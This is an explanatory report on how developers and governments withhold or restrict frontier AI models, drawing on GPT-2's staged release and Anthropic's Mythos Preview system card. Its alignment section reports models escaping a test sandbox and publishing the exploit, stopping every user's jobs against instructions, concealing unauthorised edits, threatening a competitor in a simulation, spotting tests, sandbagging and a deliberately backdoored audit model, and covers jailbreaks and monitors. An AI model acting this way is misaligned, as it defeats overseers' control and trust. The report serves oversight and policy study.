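# Deployment gating for frontier AI: refusing release, closing access, quarantine and government denial

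## What deployment gating is and the four actions it includes

Deployment gating refers to the decisions a developer or government makes to keep a frontier AI model from full public release. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such models can write prose and software, answer questions in most fields and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Writers on regulation use the term more narrowly. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) reserved it for highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely, such as designing new biochemical weapons or evading human control. They chose the word "could" because a developer often must choose precautions before anyone knows what a model can do.

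Training a model produces its weights, a very large file of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run, copy and retrain the model. General release means making a model available to anyone who accepts ordinary terms. A developer can do that through a product such as a chatbot, through an interface that programmers use to build their own software (an API), or by letting people download the weights. With a chatbot or an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can withdraw the service at any time, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

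An aligned model reliably acts as its developers and legitimate users intend. Alignment is a matter of degree, and developers infer it from tests with varying confidence. Safeguards are measures around a model that block, limit or detect harmful use. The safeguards listed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, include classifiers (programs that screen what users send and what the model returns), human review of flagged material and checks on users' identity. The Forum's members usually layer several of these. Developers or governments turn to gating when they doubt that alignment and safeguards together make general release acceptable.

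### The four actions

A deployment gate is a point at which someone decides what access to a model to allow, based on stated evidence and with conditions attached. This report covers four outcomes short of unrestricted release: refusing release, closing access, quarantine and government denial.

Release refusal is a developer's decision not to make a finished model available outside the company. Staff may still use it for their own work, which is called internal deployment. A closed access class is a defined group of vetted users who may use a model, or some of its capabilities, when others may not. Quarantine keeps a model in an isolated environment where named people may study or use it only for stated research purposes. These limits apply to the company's own engineers as well as outsiders. Deployment denial is an order by a public authority that forbids, suspends or narrows the deployment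 of a model.

| Action | Who decides | Who keeps access | What the decider wants to prevent | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release refusal | The developer | Company staff, within the company's own rules | Harm to or by outside users, from misuse or from the model's own behaviour | Retraining, new safeguards or new tests that meet the developer's bar |
| Closed access class | The developer, sometimes in consultation with a government | Vetted users and company staff | Dangerous capabilities reaching people likely to misuse them | Evidence that a wider group can use the model safely |
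| Quarantine | The developer or another holder of the model | Named people, for stated research only | Theft, escape or damage, including damage inside the company | Findings that settle the safety question, or deletion of the model |
| Deployment denial | A public authority | Whoever the order leaves out, if the developer can serve them separately | Harm to the public or to national security | A licence, a change to the order, or a court ruling against it |

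One action can lead to another, as when a government denial leads a developer to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access by foreign nationals to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company then shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

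These terms are not standardised. This report divides the practice into four actions, but companies, lawyers and journalists divide it differently. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, observed that the field had no overarching standard for responsible release and no body to set one. She used "gated" for any selective grant of access, which is narrower than the use here. The Frontier Model Forum uses "sandboxing" to mean that a developer cuts a running model off from sensitive systems by limiting its network access and file permissions. This is the technical half of a quarantine, and it does not cover who may use the model or for what purpose.

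The meaning of "release" can change within a single document. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a published account of the model's tests and risks), Anthropic wrote that it had decided to release the model to a small number of partners, and a few pages later that the model "has not been released". Both statements are true in some sense of the word. In the terms used here, Mythos Preview had a closed access class and no general release.

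### Refusing a release and refusing a request

In most writing on AI, "refusal" means request refusal, in which a model declines a single harmful request from a user. Developers train models to do this by collecting examples of the responses they want, including refusals to give bomb-making instructions, and adjusting the weights until the model imitates them. Request refusal happens after deployment, and the model remains available for everything else.

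A release refusal is a decision by people at the company to withhold a whole model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to act beyond the tasks users had authorised, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model also did not always accurately report what it had done. The coverage was less clear about whether OpenAI had postponed or abandoned the model. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* uses "pauses" in its headline but "scrapped" in its opening sentence.

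Request refusals and release refusals also fail in different ways. Users can get round a request refusal by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The Frontier Model Forum also points to research in which fine-tuning, a further round of training on new examples, quickly undid safety training, sometimes with only dozens of harmful examples. Outsiders cannot prompt a model that was never released, but they can defeat a release refusal by stealing the weights. A release refusal by itself also does not prevent harm during internal deployment. A developer whose model's request refusals break easily has a reason to refuse release, especially of the weights, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model.

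### From GPT-2 to a rule for deployment

The modern debate about holding models back began with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would publish only a much smaller version. OpenAI withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company called the decision an experiment. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work, and claimed only that withholding it would at first reduce how many organisations could publish such a model and give others time to discuss the implications.

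In May 2019 OpenAI named the method "staged release", which meant publishing a family of models gradually, from smaller to larger, so that people could assess the effects after each step. It released a 345-million-parameter version and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research, an early example of closed access. The full model followed nine months after the first announcement. By then, researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's output. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next size down scored 6.72, so the last step seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse. The lack of strong evidence is equally consistent with staging having given people time to prepare and with GPT-2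 never having been very dangerous. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Staging added time between release steps, but the developer still chose who received early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering findings.

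Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, thought there was a better tool than staged publication. He classed the GPT-2 release as selective disclosure of information. The smaller versions were weaker at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could modify it or pass it on. He argued that when a technology has both good and bad uses, no amount of information lets people achieve only the good ones. He cited DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users could get no text from it unless they found substitute code online, which restored its full function.

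Structured access starts from the fact that weights are both information and a tool. A developer can keep the file and lend out the use of it, much as a keycard opens certain rooms of a building without handing over the plans. Shevlane distinguished two sets of controls:

- Use controls govern who may use the system, for what and how. Some sit in the model itself, others in the procedure by which people reach it, such as vetting or limits on the number of queries.
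- Modification and reproduction controls stop users from stripping out the use controls, whether by retraining the model or by building a copy of it.

His main example was GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI offered through an API to approved users. OpenAI generally allowed applications that extracted keywords from a passage, banned spam, and judged applications that wrote social media posts case by case. It could monitor use, block users who broke the rules, and change the rules later. A closed access class today depends on the same controls.

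Critics of structured access object that it concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replied that open release gives each user freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. He added that governments or independent bodies could set the access rules instead of companies. The first point is persuasive, but the second depends on institutions that he could only propose, and the developer sets the rules until they exist.

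Solaiman replaced the choice between open and closed with a gradient of six levels, based on systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, but their developers have less control over the risks. A developer can also restrict hosted, API or download access to selected people. This works badly for downloads because recipients can share the files. Stability AI, an image-generation company, offered its Stable Diffusion model on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosting began.

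Keeping a model entirely from public use was not new in 2026. Solaiman's gradient had already listed Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher as fully closed. *Claude Mythos*, by the commentator thezvi, mistakenly called Mythos Preview the first model other than GPT-2 that its developer initially kept from public use altogether. Full closure is not always gating, since companies also keep systems to themselves for commercial reasons.

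Anderljung and colleagues outlined a rule for choosing among the options, which neither Shevlane nor Solaiman offered. They proposed that a model's assessed risk should determine how its developer may deploy it, and gave an example mapping with four levels. The table below shows the deployment rules for each level and the imaginary systems they used to illustrate it.

| Assessed risk to public safety | What the developer should do | Illustrative system |
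|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even with later enhancements | Deploy with no extra restriction under frontier AI rules | A chatbot that answers elementary-school questions about biology |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Restrict transfer of the weights to high-risk parties and monitor closely, for instance for 12 months | An assistant that synthesises scientific literature at a human level but has no novel insights |
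| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | Check users' identities, limit fine-tuning, prohibit certain applications and monitor strictly | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them |
| Severe risks that the developer cannot mitigate with enough confidence | Do not deploy; secure the model against theft and consider deleting it; experiment only with great caution and with independent experts | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture |

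The paper already contains early versions of most of the four actions. Its identity checks and restricted applications suggest a closed access class, and its rule for severe risks combines refusing release with something close to quarantine. It also discusses deployment licences and supervisory authorities with enforcement powers, either of which would let a government deny deployment. Its contribution is the link from evidence to action. It leaves open how to measure the risk, and acknowledges that even its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

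Companies adopted part of the scheme voluntarily. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve developers with published safety policies. Nine of these policies contained conditions for halting deployment. Many developers tied their precautions to capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which stronger measures apply.

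All four actions came into use on leading models only in 2026. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners in defensive cybersecurity in April, and OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Between those dates, the US government issued its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig described as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind. Export control laws govern transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department stretched them to cover the mere use of a model. Quarantine was more tentative. Anthropic held an early version of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it widely, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. This was the first time Anthropic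 had imposed such a wait on itself.

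## Why a well-aligned model may still be withheld

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case so far of a developer withholding a model that it considered well aligned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as the company's best-aligned release to date, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension the company could measure. Anthropic also believed that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released. However, the main reason Anthropic kept it from general release was its skill at breaking into software, rather than that risk.

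A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still pose more risk, because people give it harder tasks and watch it less. Anthropic explained how a model could be both the best aligned and the riskiest by comparing it to a seasoned mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the guide for harder climbs in more remote places, and the extra danger can outweigh the extra care.

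### What the alignment tests found

Much of the evidence for better alignment comes from an automated audit. An investigator model worked through about 1,150 scenarios, many designed to draw out bad behaviour such as helping a criminal or deceiving a user, and a judge model scored the transcripts. Anthropic ran the scenarios twice, first with its previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, as both investigator and judge, and then with Mythos Preview in both roles. It found no sign that either model scored itself more leniently. Attempts at misuse succeeded less than half as often against Mythos Preview as against Opus 4.6, and deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half.

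Other tests gave a more mixed picture:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refused malicious coding requests | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| Completed benign and dual-use coding requests | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| Refused malicious tasks when operating a computer | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| Declined, fully or partly, to help with AI safety research | 18% | 12% |
| Carried on undermining AI safety research after testers had written the first steps into its history | 12% in an early version, 7% in a later one | 3% |
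| Completed a harmful side task, on instruction, without a monitor noticing | 4–5% | 0–3% |

The gain in refusing malicious computer tasks is within the margin of error. The results that least support the claim of better alignment come from outside testers, who checked whether models would continue attempts already under way to undermine research. When an early version of Mythos Preview did continue, its actions failed to match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic was disappointed but considered this a fairly narrow weakness alongside general improvements in the model. The same technique was less likely to draw it into ordinary misuse, such as help with weapons, and it was less inclined to compromise research of its own accord. The test is also an imperfect guide to real use, where a model would first have to start undermining the research itself,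 which the testers never saw Mythos Preview do unprompted.

The evidence for greater risk comes mainly from incidents during Anthropic's own testing and use. Staff saw a few dozen significant ones, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured test computer and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit that gave it broad internet access, and sent the message. It then posted details of the exploit, without being asked, on several obscure but public websites. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful.

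A few incidents involved concealment. One earlier version found a way to edit files without permission, then took steps to keep the edits out of the project's change history. During such episodes, tools for reading the model's internal activity showed patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none from the final version. Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish its assigned tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

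### The reason Anthropic gave

Without human help, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's maintainers) in major operating systems and web browsers. This ability can help attackers break in as well as help defenders repair flaws, so Anthropic offered the model only to a small number of partners through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing.

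The tests support the claim of a large jump in ability, with some limits. In one test, Anthropic gave models a set of crashes in Firefox 147 and asked for working exploits. Opus 4.6 had earlier succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, although the test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed in a simulated industrial control environment and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

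Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic assessed four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and a footnote states that the policy's requirements did not lead to the decision to withhold the model.

thezvi found it alarming that the policy had missed the danger that actually led Anthropic to hold the model back. Cyberattack was not a major category in the policy's third version, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, when it already knew about Mythos. The policy does reserve the word "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as the destabilisation of global systems, and a wave of expensive break-ins could fall short of that. This defence is weaker if thezvi is right that a general release would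 have given attackers exploits for nearly all the world's software. On either view, the restriction depended on the company's judgement on the day, because no written rule required it.

Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding a well-aligned model: preventing harmful use and giving defenders time. Three other reasons could apply. The table shows what would remain of each reason if alignment were perfect.

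| Reason to withhold | Would perfect alignment remove it? |
|---|---|
| People use the model for harm while it serves them faithfully | No. The model often cannot tell who is asking or why |
| Rare failures do more damage as ability and permissions grow | Mostly. Honest mistakes would remain |
| Tests are too weak to establish alignment | No. Nobody could confirm that the alignment was perfect |
| Someone steals the model | No. A thief can retrain it |
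| Institutions need time to prepare | Only in part. Flaws in the world's software would still need repair |

### Harmful use of a faithful model

The maintainer of a widely used program might ask a model to find a flaw and write code that proves the flaw is real. An attacker can send the same request, so training the model to comply helps both of them, while training it to refuse denies the maintainer a valuable tool. Anthropic's coding tests count a high completion rate on such dual-use requests as a good result. A competent attacker would disguise a malicious request as a dual-use one, so the roughly 3% of malicious requests that Mythos Preview failed to refuse are only part of the problem.

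One objection to withholding a truly aligned model is that it should refuse to help an attacker. The commentator Janus has argued that a sufficiently intelligent model can recognize users' bad intentions and help only those with good ones. Measured refusal rates give this some support, because they rose without an increase in needless refusals in Anthropic's main audit.

thezvi saw some value in the argument but gave three reasons not to rely on it. An attacker can break a project into small requests that look harmless out of context. Many requests look identical whatever the intention behind them. The person asking may also be honest but deceived by someone else. Better judgement in the model would help with the first of these, because the pieces sometimes fit together suspiciously. It would do little for the other two, because the information that separates a good request from a bad one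 may be nowhere in the conversation.

Anthropic's own safeguards reflect this limit. The company uses classifiers to monitor three kinds of request:

- prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms
- high-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits
- ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities.

In future models for general release, Anthropic plans to block the prohibited uses and, in many or most cases, the high-risk dual uses. It does not block any of these uses for its Glasswing partners, because trusted defenders need to do this work. Whether a request is too risky therefore depends on who makes it, and the company checks who users are before giving them access to the model.

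### Rare failures with larger consequences

Anthropic described three ways greater ability raises the risk from a model's mistakes and misbehaviour. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts wrongly. It often solves problems in ways ordinary users find hard to follow, so casual supervision catches less. And because it is usually reliable, people give it wider permissions and check on it less often.

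Greater ability and wider permissions both played a part in the incidents. Escaping the test computer took a fairly sophisticated exploit, which a weaker model might have been unable to build. Stopping everyone's evaluation jobs took only access to a shared server and a careless reading of the request. Anthropic attributed the increase in incidents mostly to wider use of the model, and to a lesser extent to worse behaviour in early versions.

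Such behaviour was rare. During training, the model tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In internal use, Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. The decision to release a model depends on this rate, but also on how often the model is used and how much damage each failure causes.

A general release would also bring in users whose goals Anthropic could not foresee. Andon Labs, a testing company, put an early version of Mythos Preview in charge of a simulated vending business and told it that only the most profitable competitor would keep operating. The model turned a rival into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supply to dictate its prices. Opus 4.6 did nothing comparable. Anthropic could urge a small number of partners not to use the model where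 reckless actions might cause harm that is hard to reverse, but it would have much less influence over the general public.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on the danger of harmful actions by the model itself, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It left out any harm from outside use because so few outsiders had access. The assessment therefore supports Anthropic's decision to use the model internally, but provides little evidence about the risk of such actions under general release.

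Perfect alignment would remove most of this danger, including the shortcuts and cover-ups. But a perfectly aligned model could still get a fact wrong, and an honest mistake on a hospital's network could do as much damage as a reckless one. The risk update does not count honest mistakes either.

### When tests cannot establish alignment

The 24-hour alignment review described earlier found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead with internal use. Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only during monitored use. The automated investigator could not imitate very long working sessions well, and the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in a small sample. The handful of testers also could not reproduce the variety of work the whole staff would give the model.

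A model may also behave better when it is being tested. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into plain language, and found signs that Mythos Preview had detected a possible test in about 29% of the conversations in its main audit, mostly without mentioning it. In a sample of real internal coding sessions, such signs appeared in only seven of about 2,700 responses. When researchers suppressed these internal signals in an early version of the model, it became more willing to help with misuse, but its overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below the normal rate for Opus 4.6. The improvement over the older model seems real, though somewhat smaller than the headline scores suggest.

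Developers also read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. This is useful only if training has not taught the model to make its reasoning look good. Anthropic discovered that a technical error had given the code that scored the model's training access to this reasoning in about 8% of episodes. The company does not know how much this affected the model, but thinks it may have made the model better at keeping secrets.

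Some critics reject the word "aligned". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, compared Mythos Preview to the cleverest candidate ever to sit the civil service examination in imperial China. Whatever he privately believed, that candidate would write superb essays on Confucian ethics because he was clever enough to predict what the examiners wanted. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused Anthropic of training the model until the warning signs disappeared and then praising the result. thezvi, who reproduced both comments, thought Soares was too harsh but leaned towards his side.

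Anthropic has a partial answer to Soares. After the early incidents, it added training exercises that penalised behaviours such as seizing extra permissions. Anthropic designed these without checking them against its alignment tests, and deliberately did not recreate the situations behind the incidents. If the model now behaves better in those situations, it has learned something more general than how to pass a test. This does not answer the deeper complaint that nobody understands the internal mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who helped draft the system card, disagreed that the model's good behaviour was meaningless, but agreed that the company's safety processes would be badly inadequate for a superhuman system.

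Anthropic also tests its auditors on models it has deliberately trained to misbehave. One such model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. thezvi took this exercise as confirmation that a misaligned model could pass all the tests with a fairly simple strategy, if it settled on that strategy during training without anyone noticing.

Some evidence suggests that Mythos Preview could not have carried out every such strategy. A model could escape detection by misbehaving so rarely that a test never catches it. When researchers told Mythos Preview to take a harmless action 1% of the time, without giving it a source of randomness or suggesting a method, it took the action in none of 4,000 attempts. This result is reassuring, and thezvi broadly accepted Anthropic's assessment of the model, though less confidently than the company did.

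A developer may have reason to withhold even a perfectly aligned model, because a misaligned model that behaves well under test could produce the same scores. The developer would have to treat the two alike until it had tests that could distinguish them.

### Theft and time to prepare

A thief with the weights would escape the developer's safeguards and could train away the model's refusals. Anthropic makes versions of its models with much of the training against harmful requests removed, to measure what they can do. In a simulated campaign to discourage people from voting, such a version of Mythos Preview completed 59.5% of the success criteria on average. The normal version completed almost none, because it generally refused from the start. The refusal training had left the ability in place, and a thief could recover it. However, Anthropic judged that even the unrestricted version would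 need substantial human direction to run a real campaign.

In security tests, an early version of Mythos Preview refused to help steal its own weights, even under pressure. That addresses the danger that the model would copy itself out of the company, but people could still steal the weights without its help, which thezvi called a serious near-term worry.

Theft is nonetheless a weak reason to refuse customers access through a chatbot or an API, because neither gives them the weights. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview heavily, so the weights could have been stolen whether or not the public had access. Withholding a model may even make it more attractive to thieves, who cannot get the same abilities by opening an account. The danger of theft is a much better reason for strong security and for not publishing the weights. It is also some reason to limit API access, since users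 can train a copy of a model on its answers, as Shevlane recognised in an account of structured access.

The case for giving institutions time is stronger. When a model finds a flaw, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it, which can take much longer than the discovery. Outside tests suggest that patching would help. Mythos Preview succeeded against simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, but it failed to find new exploits where the testers had installed modern patches. By Firefox 148, Mozilla had fixed the flaws used in Anthropic's test, so those exploits would not work on an updated browser.

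Anthropic also needed time to develop safeguards for later models that it could release generally, and it planned to use what it learned from Mythos Preview to do so. If Mythos Preview could have recognised every attacker, Anthropic would have had less need to wait for those safeguards, but other attackers using other tools could still have found the flaws in the world's software.

However, a delay helps only if people use it. It does not help an organisation that never installs the patches, so the need for time cannot justify withholding a model indefinitely.

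### Marketing and concentrated power

A company that announces a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful its technology is. Sceptics can point to GPT-2, which looks harmless today. Anthropic also designed most of the tests, chose which results to publish and decided who could check them.

thezvi accepted Anthropic's account for three reasons. The company had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs, it had won the cooperation of the largest technology and security firms, and a false claim would quickly have backfired. The demonstrations are the best of these, because engineers can check whether a bug is real. The cooperation of large firms counts for less, since they gained early access to a valuable tool by taking part. Anthropic also published failures that a pure advertisement would probably have left out, including the model's defeat by a well-configured sandbox and the errors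 in its own safety processes.

These points make it likely that the abilities were real, but whether withholding the model was necessary also depends on how much harm the public would have done with it and how well safeguards would have worked. A claim that a model is dangerous can be true even when it is good for business, so a commercial motive is a reason to ask for independent testing rather than dismiss the claim.

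The objection about power is harder to answer. For a time, Anthropic had an exceptional ability to break into the world's software and also decided which organisations could use it first to repair their own systems. thezvi observed that the company could in theory have used the exploits itself and had declined to. thezvi also hoped that the US government would not take over the model's attack capabilities, and asked who would have a say in when to widen access.

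The developer also keeps the model for its own work. Technical staff at Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without any AI, although the company calculated that this less than doubled its overall pace of progress. Competitors and outside researchers without access did not get this help.

Supporters of withholding can reply that a general release would have given the same power to attackers, who can act on a new flaw before most organisations have repaired it. This seems the stronger consideration for Mythos Preview in April 2026, at least for a limited period. But it does not justify letting the developer choose the partners alone. An independent body of the kind earlier writers proposed would meet much of the objection. Better alignment would not meet it, because a model that reliably does what its developer intends gives outsiders no protection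 if those intentions change.

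## How the evidence is turned into a choice of action

Anthropic's written policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, so it did so on its own judgement. Developers publish safety policies partly to make such decisions more predictable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order in risk management. An organisation decides how much risk it will accept, identifies and analyses the dangers, and then compares its findings with that limit. A company that set the limit after seeing the results could pick one its model passes. Most existing AI standards predate frontier models and cover narrower systems, so developers have written much of the procedure themselves.

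### The steps of a gate

Testers first try to draw out the most a model can do, for instance by giving it tools and several attempts at a task. A poor result may only mean that they did not try hard enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet laws in California and the European Union, therefore treats a single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's ability in real use. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, offers a choice between finding tests that overcome the sandbagging and assuming a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

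The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds. OpenAI starts with quick automated tests whose pass marks are fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it, so the company also consults experts and commissions more expensive outside tests.

Sometimes tests don't settle whether a model has reached a danger threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattack. The assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified the model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company still paused any work on Astra that did not meet tighter security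 requirements. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, which is sensible when a wrong guess could do great harm.

Once a model crosses a threshold, or may have, the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Testers act as attackers, which is called red-teaming, and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model or its classifiers to let harmful requests through. Anthropic has long paid outsiders who find them. In 2026 it also built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal was for the system to match or exceed the combined findings of all the participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as met in October, though Anthropic judged the comparison itself. If Anthropic is right, a developer can no longer be reassured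 by a bounty programme that finds few jailbreaks, because a well-equipped attacker could automate the search too.

An alignment assessment examines how the model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it. Besides audits like those Anthropic ran on Mythos Preview, OpenAI measures how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to supervise than one that leaves it out. The results affect the choice of protections, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on monitoring the model and isolating it from other systems. It relies more on alignment as it gives the model wider access.

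Staff then set out the case for or against going ahead, and someone with authority decides. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. If the decision relied on a classifier, for example, the company should use this record to reconsider it when someone publishes a reliable jailbreak after release.

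A model goes through this process more than once. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches outsiders. Earlier gates have become more important because risks now emerge while a model is still in development, as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

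### What the companies' policies require

The leading developers broadly agree on the procedure but differ on which dangers trigger it and how much the written rules settle in advance.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, as of December 2025 |
| Main dangers covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, AI that greatly speeds up research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
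| How the rules work | Regular reports that argue the case on risk | Two thresholds, High and Critical, with set responses | Critical Capability Levels, which call for stronger security and limits on deployment |

OpenAI gives the most detailed definitions. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical capability opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

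| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
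| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had not specified safeguards for Critical when it published the framework, so the rule was to halt development until it did.

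Astra tested that rule. OpenAI paused two weeks of the training that prepares models for deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold, but did not announce a halt to all development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company was also rewriting the framework as models approached or reached its thresholds. A strict rule is easy to write while the threshold is far away, so its first real test comes when it becomes hard to follow.

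Anthropic has moved away from fixed responses. Its original policy required a matching set of safeguards for each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The third version, from February 2026, depends more on argument. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says its most important elements are a safety roadmap, reports on overall risk every three to six months, and points at which senior executives, the board and the company's oversight trust can veto a major advance. He concludes that the policy is a plan with no real commitments, so outsiders have to trust the company.

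The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists in its contents procedures for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access, which could reduce the need for trust. Anthropic has also revised its thresholds for automated research and new biological and chemical weapons. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of the policy.

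Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each capability level at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. As quoted by METR, a model reaches the first level for weapons of mass destruction when it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. According to METR, the company also commits to drawing out a model's full abilities, specifies when to test, and provides for internal and external oversight.

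The dangers a policy lists affect how a model is assessed. Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattack fell outside the main categories of Anthropic's policy. At OpenAI or Google DeepMind, it would have fallen within a listed category, and testers would have had to compare it with a threshold. A policy built on argument can handle a danger its authors did not foresee if the people applying it notice the danger and want to act.

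The law requires developers to have thresholds but largely lets them choose what those are. California requires large developers to publish how they define and assess theirs. The EU's code of practice calls for measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI's Governance Framework sets a far lower bar for harm than its Preparedness Framework does, counting a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

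### The safety case

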